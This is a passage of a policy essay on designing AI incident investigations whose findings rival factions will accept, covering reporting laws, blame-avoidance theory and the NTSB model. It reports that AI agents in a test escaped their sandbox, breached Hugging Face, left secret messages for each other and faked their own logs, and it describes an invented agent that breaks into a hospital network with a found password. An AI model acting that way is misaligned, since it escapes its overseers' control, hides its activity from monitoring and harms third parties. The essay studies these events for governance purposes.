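# Designing AI incident investigations whose findings rival factions will accept

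## What an incident investigation does and who has to accept it

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use causes or nearly causes harm. An incident investigation is an organised effort to establish what happened and why, and it ends in a report. Governments have investigated air crashes, fires, terrorist attacks and epidemics this way for decades. The practice is new for AI, and nobody has settled who should investigate.

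In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps without supervision) got out of a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Any report on the causes of an event like that will be read by people with opposed interests as soon as it is published. The developer's lawyers will check whether it exposes the company to liability. Legislators who want a new law will look for proof that the old ones failed, while those who oppose one will look for proof that somebody was merely careless. Researchers who have warned for years that AI systems will slip out of human control will want to know whether this was what they warned about. Each reader has a motive to accept the convenient findings and reject the rest. The problem is to decide who should write the report, what their mandate should be (the written statement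 of what they may examine, decide and recommend), and how they should handle the evidence, so that even the people with most to lose believe the findings.

### Reporting, investigating, punishing, making policy

People often confuse four activities that follow a serious incident. Reporting means the developer tells an authority that something has happened. Investigating means finding out what happened and why. Punishing is the work of prosecutors, regulators and courts, who decide whether someone broke the law and what they owe. Policy-making is the work of legislators, who respond to the incident, sometimes before the other three activities are finished.

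After the Hugging Face breach, different people did each of these. OpenAI announced its part in the breach. Two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour on terms they had agreed with the company. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, and in December the House Oversight Committee heard witnesses on what Congress should do. These efforts can interfere with each other. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Bonta's suit accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. Any company that is being sued has to weigh each technical disclosure against how a plaintiff could use it.

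### What counts as accepting a finding

Here, a group accepts a finding if it is willing to treat it as settled. A group can accept one part of a report and dispute another, so it makes sense to judge acceptance at four levels.

| Level | Question | Sign that a group has accepted the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | What happened, in what order, and to whom? | The group uses the report's chronology and figures in its own documents, awkward ones included |
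| Causes | Why did it happen? | The group cites a causal finding that hurts its own case |
| Responsibility | Who ought to have acted differently? | The group concedes fault on its own side, or drops an accusation that the report did not support |
| Remedies | What should change? | The group votes for, pays for or obeys a measure that it used to oppose |

Acceptance of a report is easier to judge when a faction has to give something up to show it. A press release welcoming the report requires no sacrifice, and silence is hard to interpret. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, went back to the eight California members of Congress who in 2024 had opposed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Most declined to comment on the breach or did not reply.

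The reactions to Hugging Face show that people can agree on one level and disagree on another. None of the main parties disputes that OpenAI's agents left the test environment and attacked another company, but they disagree about the causes. Representative Ro Khanna, one of the eight, told Mission Local that the cause was reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for reaching its goals. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that prefers existing law to new rules, traced the incident to human decisions. "People designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives," he told the House committee, according to Johnson (2026) in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable"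 because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. All three accounts could be true at once, but they differ over which cause should be fixed and who should fix it.

Chilson and the attorney general nearly agree, but this is weak evidence of acceptance, because existing law already handles human carelessness and a finding of carelessness therefore suits Chilson's case. OpenAI's conduct on remedies is a better example. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company asked California to extend SB 53, an AI safety law it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation, which would bind OpenAI itself. But the request was narrow, covering conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, and a company can back a new rule without admitting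 that it did anything wrong under the old ones.

### Why acceptance is not truth

A report can win wide agreement because it leaves out the contested part or words it vaguely enough for everyone to sign, while the people a correct report harms most may reject it outright. Whether a finding is true depends on the logs, the documents and the tests that other people can repeat, not on how many readers are satisfied with it. Accuracy and acceptance can even conflict in the design of an inquiry. Giving each faction a seat, for example, may secure agreement only by dropping a finding that one of them could not accept.

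People who refuse to concede an argument sometimes still accept the facts. In 2024 the eight members of Congress called the concerns behind SB 1047 "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them science fiction. After the breach the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local: "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong." He has a good case on the narrow point, since AI agents did escape and attack a third party. But SB 1047 was mainly about mass death and crippled infrastructure, and the breach caused neither. A critic could accept every fact about the Hugging Face breach and still think the larger warning unproved.

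### The factions

A faction here is a group whose shared interest or belief about AI gives it a stake in what a report says. Developers see themselves, with some justification, as the people who understand the systems best. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that trusts frontier companies to design their own safeguards because they hold much of the expertise, while government checks their claims. Developers want flexible rules and protection for trade secrets, but they don't all take the same position on regulation. When SB 53 passed in 2025, only Anthropic publicly supported it, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025). OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or international frameworks to count as compliance with state law, Google took no public position, and Meta launched a political fund to resist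 regulation. Employees don't always side with their firms either. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development.

Opponents of new regulation mostly don't defend what the developers did. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wants to know where existing laws fall short before Congress writes more, and doubts that a rule that takes two or three years to develop will fit the technology that exists by then. Chilson wants the law to require reasonable care from whoever runs the system. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, poses a problem for this camp because it requires intent for criminal liability, and Johnson notes that in many of the reported cases no human asked the agent to break in anywhere. An investigation that confirmed this would be a fair test of whether opponents of regulation can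 accept a finding they don't like.

Researchers who fear loss of control think AI systems may come to evade the people who run them, with irreversible consequences. Several of them signed a letter to Senate leaders, published in September by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), which describes "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" from the most advanced systems. For this group, the unwelcome finding would be that the incident resulted from a badly built sandbox and revealed little about the models.

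Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Cause signed the same letter, but consumer and civil rights groups tend to start from the familiar complaint that companies sell products that hurt people and then write their own safety rules. They worry about chatbots that harm children and automated decisions that discriminate, so they might see a report only about runaway agents as a distraction.

Another group thinks the dangers are exaggerated. They regard runaway AI as a speculative fear and object to laws based on it. Their vocabulary has spread since 2024, and California's lawyers now write of "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI when arguing that OpenAI is to blame.

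These factions do not line up well with the political parties. House Democrats have promised investigations and new constraints from January 2027, while Republicans on the committee complained that agencies were not enforcing existing laws. But a Democratic governor vetoed a Democratic senator's bill in 2024, and Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, both Democrats, told Mission Local they did not regret opposing it. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has suggested making developers criminally liable for their agents' hacks. The Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative think tank, and Public Citizen both signed the September letter. Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that seven of the 26 founders of a new House caucus on AI safety are Republicans, despite White House opposition to regulation. The caucus cited polling in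 which 43% of voters trusted neither party to manage AI. That evidence suggests that an investigating panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would not represent the sides of this dispute.

The people who can obstruct action on a report have to accept it, but not everyone does. That means the developers, who hold the evidence and run the systems, and enough legislators from both parties to change a law. The outside groups matter because legislators and journalists turn to them to judge whether a technical finding is sound.

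### What developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to require incident reports from frontier developers. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines four kinds of incident:

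1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm. The term covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evades control.
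3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Accounts of the Hugging Face breach mention no deaths, no injuries and no damage near a billion dollars, so the first three do not apply. The fourth is harder to rule out. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. The statute excludes only tests designed to elicit such deception, and OpenAI was testing skill at hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and attributes the gap partly to it. The remaining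 condition is materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether an event meets it. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency services office, told state legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He may well be right, though a lawyer could argue the other side.

The harm conditions were chosen during drafting. San Francisco Public Press found that the July 2025 draft covered theft or alteration of a model's core code that could lead to safety risks, and that an amendment on 5 September limited the duty to cases of injury or death. Nobody in the Capitol took credit for the edits.

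New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. An early version covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no harm had followed. The final definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), reproduces California's four kinds of incident. When the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report this small class of events, compared with 15 days in California.

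The European Union's AI Act, as described in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), defines a "serious incident" as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Reports are due within two days for infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and fifteen otherwise. Unlawful discrimination by an AI system could therefore count in Europe but not in California. The European definition excludes near misses and has no equivalent of California's clause on deception. Whoever writes the definition partly decides which groups' concerns are recorded.

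All these duties also depend on the developer noticing the incident. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents from a public database and found that internal monitoring had caught only 24 of them. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the others. Of the incidents where the EU's reporting rule would be relevant, 82.9% had no public evidence of a report. These figures are weak evidence of how many firms broke the law, because they come from keyword searches of published accounts, some older than the AI Act, and problems that companies fixed quietly never reach such a database. The Hugging Face case also fits the pattern of discovery by outsiders, since the victim detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

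### A report with no investigator

If the developer does notice and report an incident, California's form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The emergency services office "shall review" the report, but the reporting section does not let the office question engineers or demand logs, or require it to publish a finding on causes. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so factions cannot identify the incidents, let alone accept or reject findings about them.

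New York's arrangement is much the same, but an office in the Department of Financial Services reads the reports. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) keeps the reports confidential and starts the annual summaries in 2028. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) also lets the office consider requiring further information after a critical safety incident. That information could help an investigator if the state ever appointed one.

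ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025) predicted that enforcement in California would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The last of these is roughly what happened. On 29 September 2026 Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Seven weeks later he sued under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. A subpoena can obtain documents that a company would never show to invited researchers. But the attorney general is asking whether OpenAI broke the law, and his account of the causes is now one side's case in a lawsuit.

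## The view that investigations exist to manage blame

Many political scientists and journalists doubt that governments set up inquiries to find things out, which is a problem for anyone relying on a neutral inquiry to correct a one-sided account. On the sceptical view, a minister who announces an inquiry is mostly trying to get through an immediate political crisis. The announcement looks like action and lets the minister put off awkward questions until the report comes out, by which time the minister may be in another job. Elledge (2025), in *The public inquiry industrial complex*, accused British lawmakers of trying to "launder controversial issues" this way. According to Critch (2023), in *Britain’s ‘favoured response’ to crises*, one camp of academics thinks inquiries provide accountability and the other thinks they serve the interests of the state. If the second camp is right, the factions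 reading a report on an AI incident have good reason to distrust it.

### Why officials fear blame more than they want credit

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, a tendency known as negativity bias. Suppose a minister can make a million people £100 richer by making another million £100 poorer. The plan would lose more votes than it gained, because the losers will remember it at the next election and most of the winners will not. The minister's safest course is to drop the plan or get somebody else to decide.

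Weaver concluded that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit. They keep subjects that could bring blame off the agenda, find scapegoats, leave hard decisions to others, or switch to the popular side. They will even give up powers that could win them credit. In 1988, for example, Congress let a commission draw up a list of military bases to close and kept only the right to reject the whole list. Members lost the chance to be seen saving a local base, but they also became harder to blame for closing one.

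Experiments broadly support the premise. Munis and Ashton found that people need less negative information than positive information to reach a judgement, and that voters punish politicians for bad behaviour faster than they reward them for good. In most cases the bias was stronger against politicians of the opposing party. Kuipers and Brändström point out in *Accountability and Blame Avoidance After Crises* that disasters generally leave people worse off, which strengthens the bias. Officials can earn hardly any credit from an AI incident, and nobody will thank a regulator for preventing a break-in.

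### Changing the story, the culprit or the policy

In *The Blame Game* (2011), the government scholar Christopher Hood sorted the methods of blame avoidance into presentation, agency (the choice of who is responsible) and policy.

Presentation means arguing that the harm was small or that the fault lay elsewhere. Miller and Reeves (2021), in *Pass the buck or the buck stops here?*, cite Jack Young, the mayor of Baltimore, who in 2019 responded to nearly 300 homicides by saying "I'm not committing the murders".

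An official who uses an agency strategy hands risky work to a contractor or a separate public body, and blames them when it goes wrong. Markus Hinterleitner's *Blame Games in Germany* describes how Angela Merkel's government repeatedly declared its support for an inquiry into botched investigations, and blamed administrative bodies each time the inquiry found another mistake. A government can sincerely welcome an inquiry into someone else's conduct. Politicians seem to shift blame readily. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* describes research by Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan in which performance data made elected officials more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the results were poor.

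Policy strategies limit blame by changing what the official does. A common one is following a fixed rule instead of using judgement. When Jonathan Snow of California's emergency services office told legislators that the Hugging Face hack fell below the reporting threshold, he could point to a definition that other people had written into law. Nothing suggests that Snow was dodging the question, but the rule would also have protected an official who was trying to dodge it.

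An inquiry lets a minister say that somebody is looking into the matter, hand the question to a judge, and put off any decision until the judge reports. In *Scything the grass* (2007), the political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan notes another argument from the literature, that an inquiry can block rival investigations by parliamentary committees or the police.

Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish blame avoidance before an event from blame avoidance after it, and the first kind may matter more in AI. Narrowing the definition of a reportable incident makes it less likely that anyone will hear of an event and demand an inquiry. California's amendment of September 2025 could have had that effect, whether or not its drafters intended it.

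### Crises as contests between rival accounts

*Crisis exploitation* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2009) describes the aftermath of a disaster as a contest between governments and their critics. Both want to escape blame, gain political strength and advance policies they already favoured. So each side puts forward its own account of how serious the event was, what caused it and who was responsible.

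People often argue first about how serious the event was. Defenders of existing policy call it an unlucky accident, while critics call it a symptom of something larger. If the defenders win, the matter may end there, since few people want a public inquiry into an accident. Otherwise the argument moves on to causes. Officials escape blame if the cause was a freak storm or a foreign attacker, but a failure inside an organisation raises the question of who was running it. Blame may then fall on one person, or be spread across so many that none of them has to resign.

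Factions competing over blame want control of the investigation's mandate. If a government asks an investigator how a contractor misconfigured a test environment, the investigator can work honestly and still confirm a cause the government chose beforehand.

Boin and his colleagues compared 15 crises. According to Kuipers and Brändström's summary of the results, governments tried to keep inquiries out of the legislature, where their opponents could run them, and gave most of them to expert panels or senior lawyers. The panels were still highly critical of the governments, but they tended to focus on regulation, management and culture, and their reports were less likely to end political careers. Governments may have chosen them for that reason. But bad management and weak regulation do cause disasters, so a finding that suits the government may also be correct.

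Some politicians don't fit their stories to the event, contrary to what the contest model assumes. MILAB's *New publication on illiberal policy frames and crisis narratives* (2025), a notice from a Hungarian research laboratory, summarises a study of how legislators in Austria, Germany, Hungary and the United States talked about migration and COVID-19. Their illiberal rhetoric did not closely follow the number of asylum seekers or COVID casualties. A faction that tells the same story whatever happens is unlikely to change it because of a report, so designing an investigation around winning that faction over would be a mistake.

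### When British governments appoint inquiries

Blame-avoidance theory can explain a minister's decision to appoint an inquiry as an attempt to deflect blame, and a refusal as a cover-up, so testing it requires comparing issues that led to inquiries with issues that didn't. Sulitzeanu-Kenan's *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010) makes that comparison for Britain from 1984 to 2003, under Margaret Thatcher, John Major and Tony Blair. Sulitzeanu-Kenan used national newspapers to identify issues that might have led to an inquiry, and found that 6.6% of them did. The study compared these with a random sample of the 620 that did not.

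For each issue, coders recorded how close the blame came to the government. Blame on private individuals, companies or local authorities counted as remote. The study also measured press coverage by counting articles, and took account of the government's popularity, the election calendar, the prime minister of the day and any earlier refusal to hold an inquiry. In simplified form, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × blame + b₂ × coverage + b₃ × popularity + other factors

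where p is the probability that the government appoints an inquiry. Each b is an estimate of how much one factor shifts the odds when the others stay the same. Because inquiries are so rare, a study of this kind has to include more of them than a random draw would produce, and then correct the constant b₀. If half the cases in a sample had inquiries, an uncorrected model would put the ordinary chance of getting one at about 50%, when the true figure was nearer one in fifteen.

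Short-term blame avoidance, media attention and the government's popularity all strongly influenced the decision whether to open an inquiry. This is good evidence for the sceptics, since a government that only wanted to learn from a disaster would have no reason to look at its poll ratings first. But the evidence covers only one country and three prime ministers, and it concerns why inquiries begin, not whether their reports were accurate.

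A more popular version of the theory, that an inquiry makes the public lose interest, has less support. British politicians call this kicking a problem "into the long grass". Sulitzeanu-Kenan tested it in the 2007 paper by counting newspaper articles for eight weeks after 18 events that led to public inquiries and 22 prominent events that did not. Coverage did not fade significantly faster after the events that led to inquiries (p = 0.229). People probably believe the claim because inquiries tend to follow the biggest stories, which lose the most coverage in the first few weeks anyway. An early version of the analysis also seemed to show the effect, before Sulitzeanu-Kenan chose comparison events with similar initial coverage. With only 40 events, the study could have missed a modest effect, and it doesn't cover the years that an inquiry can take.

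A review does not always relieve the pressure on a minister, either. *Blame Games in the UK* recounts how the work and pensions minister announced another review of the troubled Child Support Agency in January 2006. Opponents treated it as an evasion, and the Liberal Democrats repeated their call to abolish the agency.

### Taking the blame instead

Officials may also be wrong about what protects them. In experiments with a nationally representative panel and paid online volunteers, Miller and Reeves showed Americans descriptions of real and invented crises. They randomly assigned participants to read that an elected executive had accepted the blame, shifted it to others, or done neither, then asked whether they approved of the executive, would vote for them and thought them a good leader. Executives who accepted blame kept more support than those who deflected it, mainly because people thought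 better of their leadership. Deflecting blame either didn't help executives or hurt them. The results held when the researchers accounted for party and the severity of the crisis.

Kuipers and Brändström conclude that denial is both the most common strategy and the least effective, which suggests that officials keep deflecting blame partly because they misjudge what works. But a survey doesn't capture the legal risk of admitting fault, so the findings apply better to a governor or the head of a regulator than to a company facing a lawsuit. A leader can also accept blame in general terms, by saying "the buck stops here", and still dispute every finding in the report.

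### An invented case: the hospital break-in

Suppose a billing company uses an AI agent to process insurance claims for several hospitals. One claim lacks a document, so the agent finds an old administrator's password in a shared folder, uses it to break into a hospital's network, and changes some settings while searching for the document. The appointments system goes down for two days and the hospital has to postpone operations.

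Investigators establish that an engineer at the billing company had switched off human approval for unusual actions. They also find that the developer's training rewarded the agent for finishing tasks and seldom penalised it for getting round obstacles. No law required anyone to test for this behaviour before selling the agent. The investigators still have to say in their report which cause mattered most.

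| | Operator error | Flawed training | Missing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Gains: its product looks sound. Loses: customers ask why the approval step was so easy to switch off. | Gains: some credit for candour, if it confesses early. Loses: it faces lawsuits, and buyers doubt everything built on the same model. | Gains: it broke no law, and new rules will bind its rivals too. Loses: it must pay to comply, and explain any past lobbying against such rules. |
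| **Regulator** | Gains: it can punish the billing company with the powers it has. Loses: people ask why it never inspected the company. | Gains: a case for hiring technical staff. Loses: it looks out of its depth. | Gains: an excuse for the past, and perhaps new powers. Loses: legislators ask why it never warned them. |
| **Hospital** | Gains: a clear party to sue. Loses: it chose that billing company. | Gains: it looks like a victim, and the developer can afford to pay. Loses: it may have to stop using other tools built on the model. | Gains: nobody had told it what to check. Loses: compensation is harder to win, and it may face new duties itself. |
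| **Campaign for stricter AI laws** | Gains: an argument for licensing operators. Loses: its claim that the models themselves are dangerous. | Gains: evidence for that claim. Loses: opponents can say that a lawsuit will deal with it. | Gains: a reason to legislate now. Loses: a narrow new rule may satisfy everyone else. |
| **Campaign against new AI laws** | Gains: proof that ordinary negligence law is enough. Loses: it has to side against a small business. | Gains: it can say that courts and customers will punish the developer. Loses: it can no longer blame misuse. | Gains: at most, a chance to argue for a narrow repair. Loses: its claim that existing law is adequate. |

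The parties in the table can all shift blame without lying. The developer and the campaign against new laws would stress operator error, while the regulator and the campaign for stricter laws would stress missing rules. The hospital would prefer a finding of flawed training. The billing company has the fewest allies, so it is the natural scapegoat.

A sceptic would expect the published report to list all three causes without ranking them. Every faction could welcome such a report and quote the paragraph that supports its position. It would be much better evidence of acceptance if the developer cited the finding on training when it changed how it trains its models, or if the campaign for stricter laws admitted that the approval step would have stopped the break-in.

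### Inquiries that escape their appointers

The best reply to the sceptics accepts that ministers want to manage blame but disputes what follows. Ministers often have less choice than the theory suggests. The Institute for Government's *How government inquiries succeed* (2025) points out that the recent British inquiries into the Post Office scandal, infected blood and the violence at Orgreave all came after earlier investigations had failed and victims and their families had campaigned at length. A sceptic can fairly answer that giving in to a campaign is also blame avoidance, once refusing would do ministers more damage than agreeing. But this means that campaigners have some power over how damaging a refusal would be, and they can use it to bargain over the mandate as well.

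The chair has a reputation to protect too. Governments pick people with impeccable records because nobody would believe a compliant chair, and such people have the most to lose from a whitewash. Wallis (2013), in *The Logic of Fateful Choices Faced by the Leaders of Commissions*, assumes that governments keep exerting influence covertly until the day the commissioners endorse their report. In the model, each commissioner on that day imagines looking back from retirement and asks whether they would be more likely to regret going along with the government or defying it. The model does not show how often commissioners choose defiance, but it explains how a government can appoint a commission for cynical reasons and still lose control of it.

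An inquiry that gives one party a political advantage can still produce findings that its rivals accept. In 1998 Blair's Labour government set up a second inquiry into Bloody Sunday, the day in January 1972 when British soldiers shot civilians in Northern Ireland. Sulitzeanu-Kenan classes inquiries like this one as claiming credit, because the events had happened under a Conservative government and Labour had little to fear. When the inquiry reported in 2010 that the killings were unjustified, a Conservative prime minister, David Cameron, accepted the finding and apologised. This is a strong example of a leader accepting an unwelcome finding, but the inquiry took 12 years, which would be far too slow for AI.

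### What the theory implies for design

*The New Politics of Public Inquiries* (Flinders, 2024) lists the traditional complaints about ministers' control of inquiries: ministers set the terms of reference, appoint the chair, control the resources, and can deflect findings and ignore recommendations. Blame-avoidance theory predicts that people who fear a report will use whichever of these powers they still hold. An independent chair is therefore not enough if the developer or a government department writes the terms of reference.

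The mandate should be written before any incident occurs. In the 2007 study, ministers announced eight of the 18 inquiries within a day of the event and took less than four days on average. At that stage they must have known far more about their own exposure to blame than about the causes. An AI mandate written in advance could cover the regulator and the legislature as well as the developer, fix the budget and publication date, and require the government to answer each recommendation in writing. A rule that starts an investigation automatically would remove the choice of whether to hold one, but people with something to fear would have a reason to define the trigger narrowly.

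Letting politicians shift some responsibility to a commission may even help them agree. Brookings' *Policy leadership and the blame trap* recommends temporary commissions so that politicians can reach deals in private without having to defend a party line in public. A legislator who could never propose an AI safety rule might vote for one that a commission proposed. But Hinterleitner (2022) argues that institutions that spread or concentrate blame affect whether a political system responds to public opinion. A report that blames everyone a little may therefore be easy both to accept and to ignore.

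The theory is much less help in deciding what is true. In the hospital case, it predicts which cause each side will favor, but it can't show whether a better-trained agent would have left the password alone. It also applies only loosely to companies, because Weaver was writing about politicians who face voters, while a developer answers to customers, investors and courts.

This view may not even fit politicians as well as it once did. *Blame avoidance and polarization* (Amitai and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2023) argues that the idea of blame assumes an electorate that shares some values, broadly agrees on the facts and holds politicians to account for what they do. Those assumptions weaken where each side dislikes and distrusts the other, and blame could then work quite differently from what the theory predicts. An official whose own voters dismiss every accusation from the other side has little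 blame to avoid, and so little reason to appoint an investigator or fear an investigation.

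## The case for a permanent board of technical investigators

A government that fears no blame may never appoint an investigator, but a permanent body does not have to wait for an appointment. The best-known example is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an American agency that investigates plane crashes, derailments and shipwrecks. Congress requires it to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, so the White House cannot decide that a crash is too embarrassing to investigate or write a convenient mandate afterward.

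People who want a similar body for AI think factions will believe technical experts who have investigated many incidents and have no power to punish anyone.

### From the crash site to the vote

Airlines must notify the NTSB of an accident immediately, and after a serious accident the board sends a "go-team" of investigators to the site. The NTSB (2024) tells companies to expect a command post, usually in a hotel, and an organisational meeting where the board divides the work among groups of specialists and names the parties to the investigation.

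A party is a company, union or public agency that the board admits to help gather facts. After an airliner crash, the parties usually include the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, joins automatically. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the board has complete discretion over the rest and admits only organisations with expertise to offer. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* estimates that a major case can involve more than 100 specialists from up to a dozen parties, and they all report to the NTSB.

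The federal regulation that FindLaw reproduces bars lawyers, and anyone who represents claimants or insurers, from representing a party. A party that breaks the rule can lose its place in the investigation. The board also keeps attorneys, reporters and the parties' press officers out of the progress meetings it holds every evening.

Investigators then collect maintenance records, flight logs, recorder data and interviews. The head of each group writes a factual report, and every party in the group checks it before the board places it in the docket, a public file. This check is probably the step that most helps rival parties accept the findings. By the time people argue in public about the cause, the manufacturer and the pilots' union have both had the chance to correct the same facts, and neither can easily disown them.

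In some cases the board also holds a hearing. Witnesses testify under oath, under subpoena if necessary, and the parties can question them. The NTSB forbids questions about fault or legal liability.

The parties have no role in the analysis. NTSB staff determine the cause and draft the report, though each party may submit proposed findings and recommendations. The board puts these submissions in the docket too, so anyone can compare a manufacturer's proposed findings with the board's.

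Finally, the board members vote in public on the findings, the recommendations and the "probable cause", their formal statement of why the accident happened. At one such meeting, the board's chair, Homendy (2026), said in *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision* that members and staff were meeting to discuss the draft for the first time. Since 2018 the law has let a majority of members confer in private, but they may not vote there. If both political parties have members on the board, at least one from each must be present. In smaller cases, the head of the relevant office often approves the report without a board meeting.

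The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives a target of 12 to 24 months for all this. The recommendations go to whoever can act on them, such as a manufacturer, an airline or the FAA. Recipients don't have to follow them, but NTSB staff keep asking what they have done in response.

### What makes the board independent

The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. Congress separated the board from the department in 1974. An investigator who works for the regulator's boss will struggle to find the regulator at fault. The NTSB now faults the FAA openly, as it did when it condemned the design of the airspace after the 2025 collision over Washington. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) notes that the board cannot regulate anyone or start an enforcement case, so a company has less to fear from talking to the board than from talking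 to the FAA. But the FAA is a party to the investigation and has access to many of the same facts, which reduces this difference.

Under the U.S. Code's *General organization* provisions, the president appoints five members for five-year terms with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to the same political party. At least three must have technical qualifications or professional standing in subjects such as accident reconstruction and safety engineering. The president may remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

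The limit on party membership still lets three members of one party outvote the other two, but it makes it likely that somebody from the other side sees the evidence and can object in public. The requirement for technical expertise probably matters more for AI, where the factions cut across the political parties.

Recent events have tested these protections. Local 10's *Trump administration abruptly removes the vice chair* (2025) reported that one vice chair had been dismissed. When a later vice chair, Michael Graham, announced his retirement, Ryan calculated in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (2026) that the board would be down to three members unless another took office before 2 October. The board legally needs three members for a quorum, so a president who disliked its findings could stop it from voting by leaving seats empty.

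The U.S. Code also bars anyone from using any part of a board report as evidence in a civil action for damages over the accident. According to the eCFR, the online federal regulations, this protects the report that contains the board's determinations, including the probable cause. The investigators' factual reports are not protected in this way, so a victim's lawyer can use the facts in court and hire an expert to argue about the cause. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case where one side tried to rely on that distinction, but the court struck the board's report and the parts of an expert's declaration that drew on it.

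A manufacturer has less reason to fight over how the board words the probable cause when it knows the law will keep that finding from a jury. AI developers might want the same rule, but it applies only to suits for damages, so a copy of it might not keep a board's report out of a state's suit for an injunction or civil penalties.

The NTSB also benefits from its record. By September 2025 it had investigated about 153,000 aviation accidents and incidents. A manufacturer that attacks the board over one crash will have to deal with the same investigators after the next one, and an airline that has seen the board find against its competitors may more readily accept a finding against itself. The NTSB attributes the adoption of many safety features to "our reputation for objectivity and thoroughness", but this is weak evidence because the agency was describing itself in a request for money. A good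 reputation among aviation engineers may also mean little to people outside the industry.

### Does the party system favour industry?

Featherston and Sterman report in *Fly By* that the board's heavy reliance on outside help raises doubts about its independence. The NTSB has little choice, since it had only 416 employees in September 2025, takes on more than 1,300 domestic cases a year, and cannot know a new aircraft better than the company that built it. So the manufacturer's engineers help interpret the records, while the passengers' families, who may suspect the manufacturer, cannot take part. Some board members also come from industry. According to their NTSB biographies, Graham spent 22 years at Textron Aviation, an aircraft maker, and John DeLeeuw, who joined in March 2026, had been a safety director at American Airlines.

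Both sides can cite a recent case. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after take-off. Two months later Homendy told a Senate committee that Boeing had still not named the workers who dealt with door plugs at its factory, and that investigators could not get a record of the work. In June Boeing gave reporters unpublished details of the investigation. The board responded by cutting off Boeing's access to investigative information and its right to question witnesses at the coming hearing. A year later the board determined that four critical bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft to the airline, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

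Boeing's participation in the investigation did not prevent a damaging finding, but missing bolts are hard to explain away. One case can't rule out favouritism in subtler judgements, where it would more likely show, such as how much weight to give a pilot's mistake compared with a confusing cockpit.

Defenders of the party system also argue that the parties watch each other. If the manufacturer blames the crew, the pilots' union has specialists in the same groups who can read the same data. This argument works as long as the parties are rivals. But the manufacturer, the airline and the FAA may all find it easier to blame a dead pilot than to admit having built, bought or approved a bad design. In that case, the union is the only party with a reason to object.

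### Two crashes that governments could not agree on

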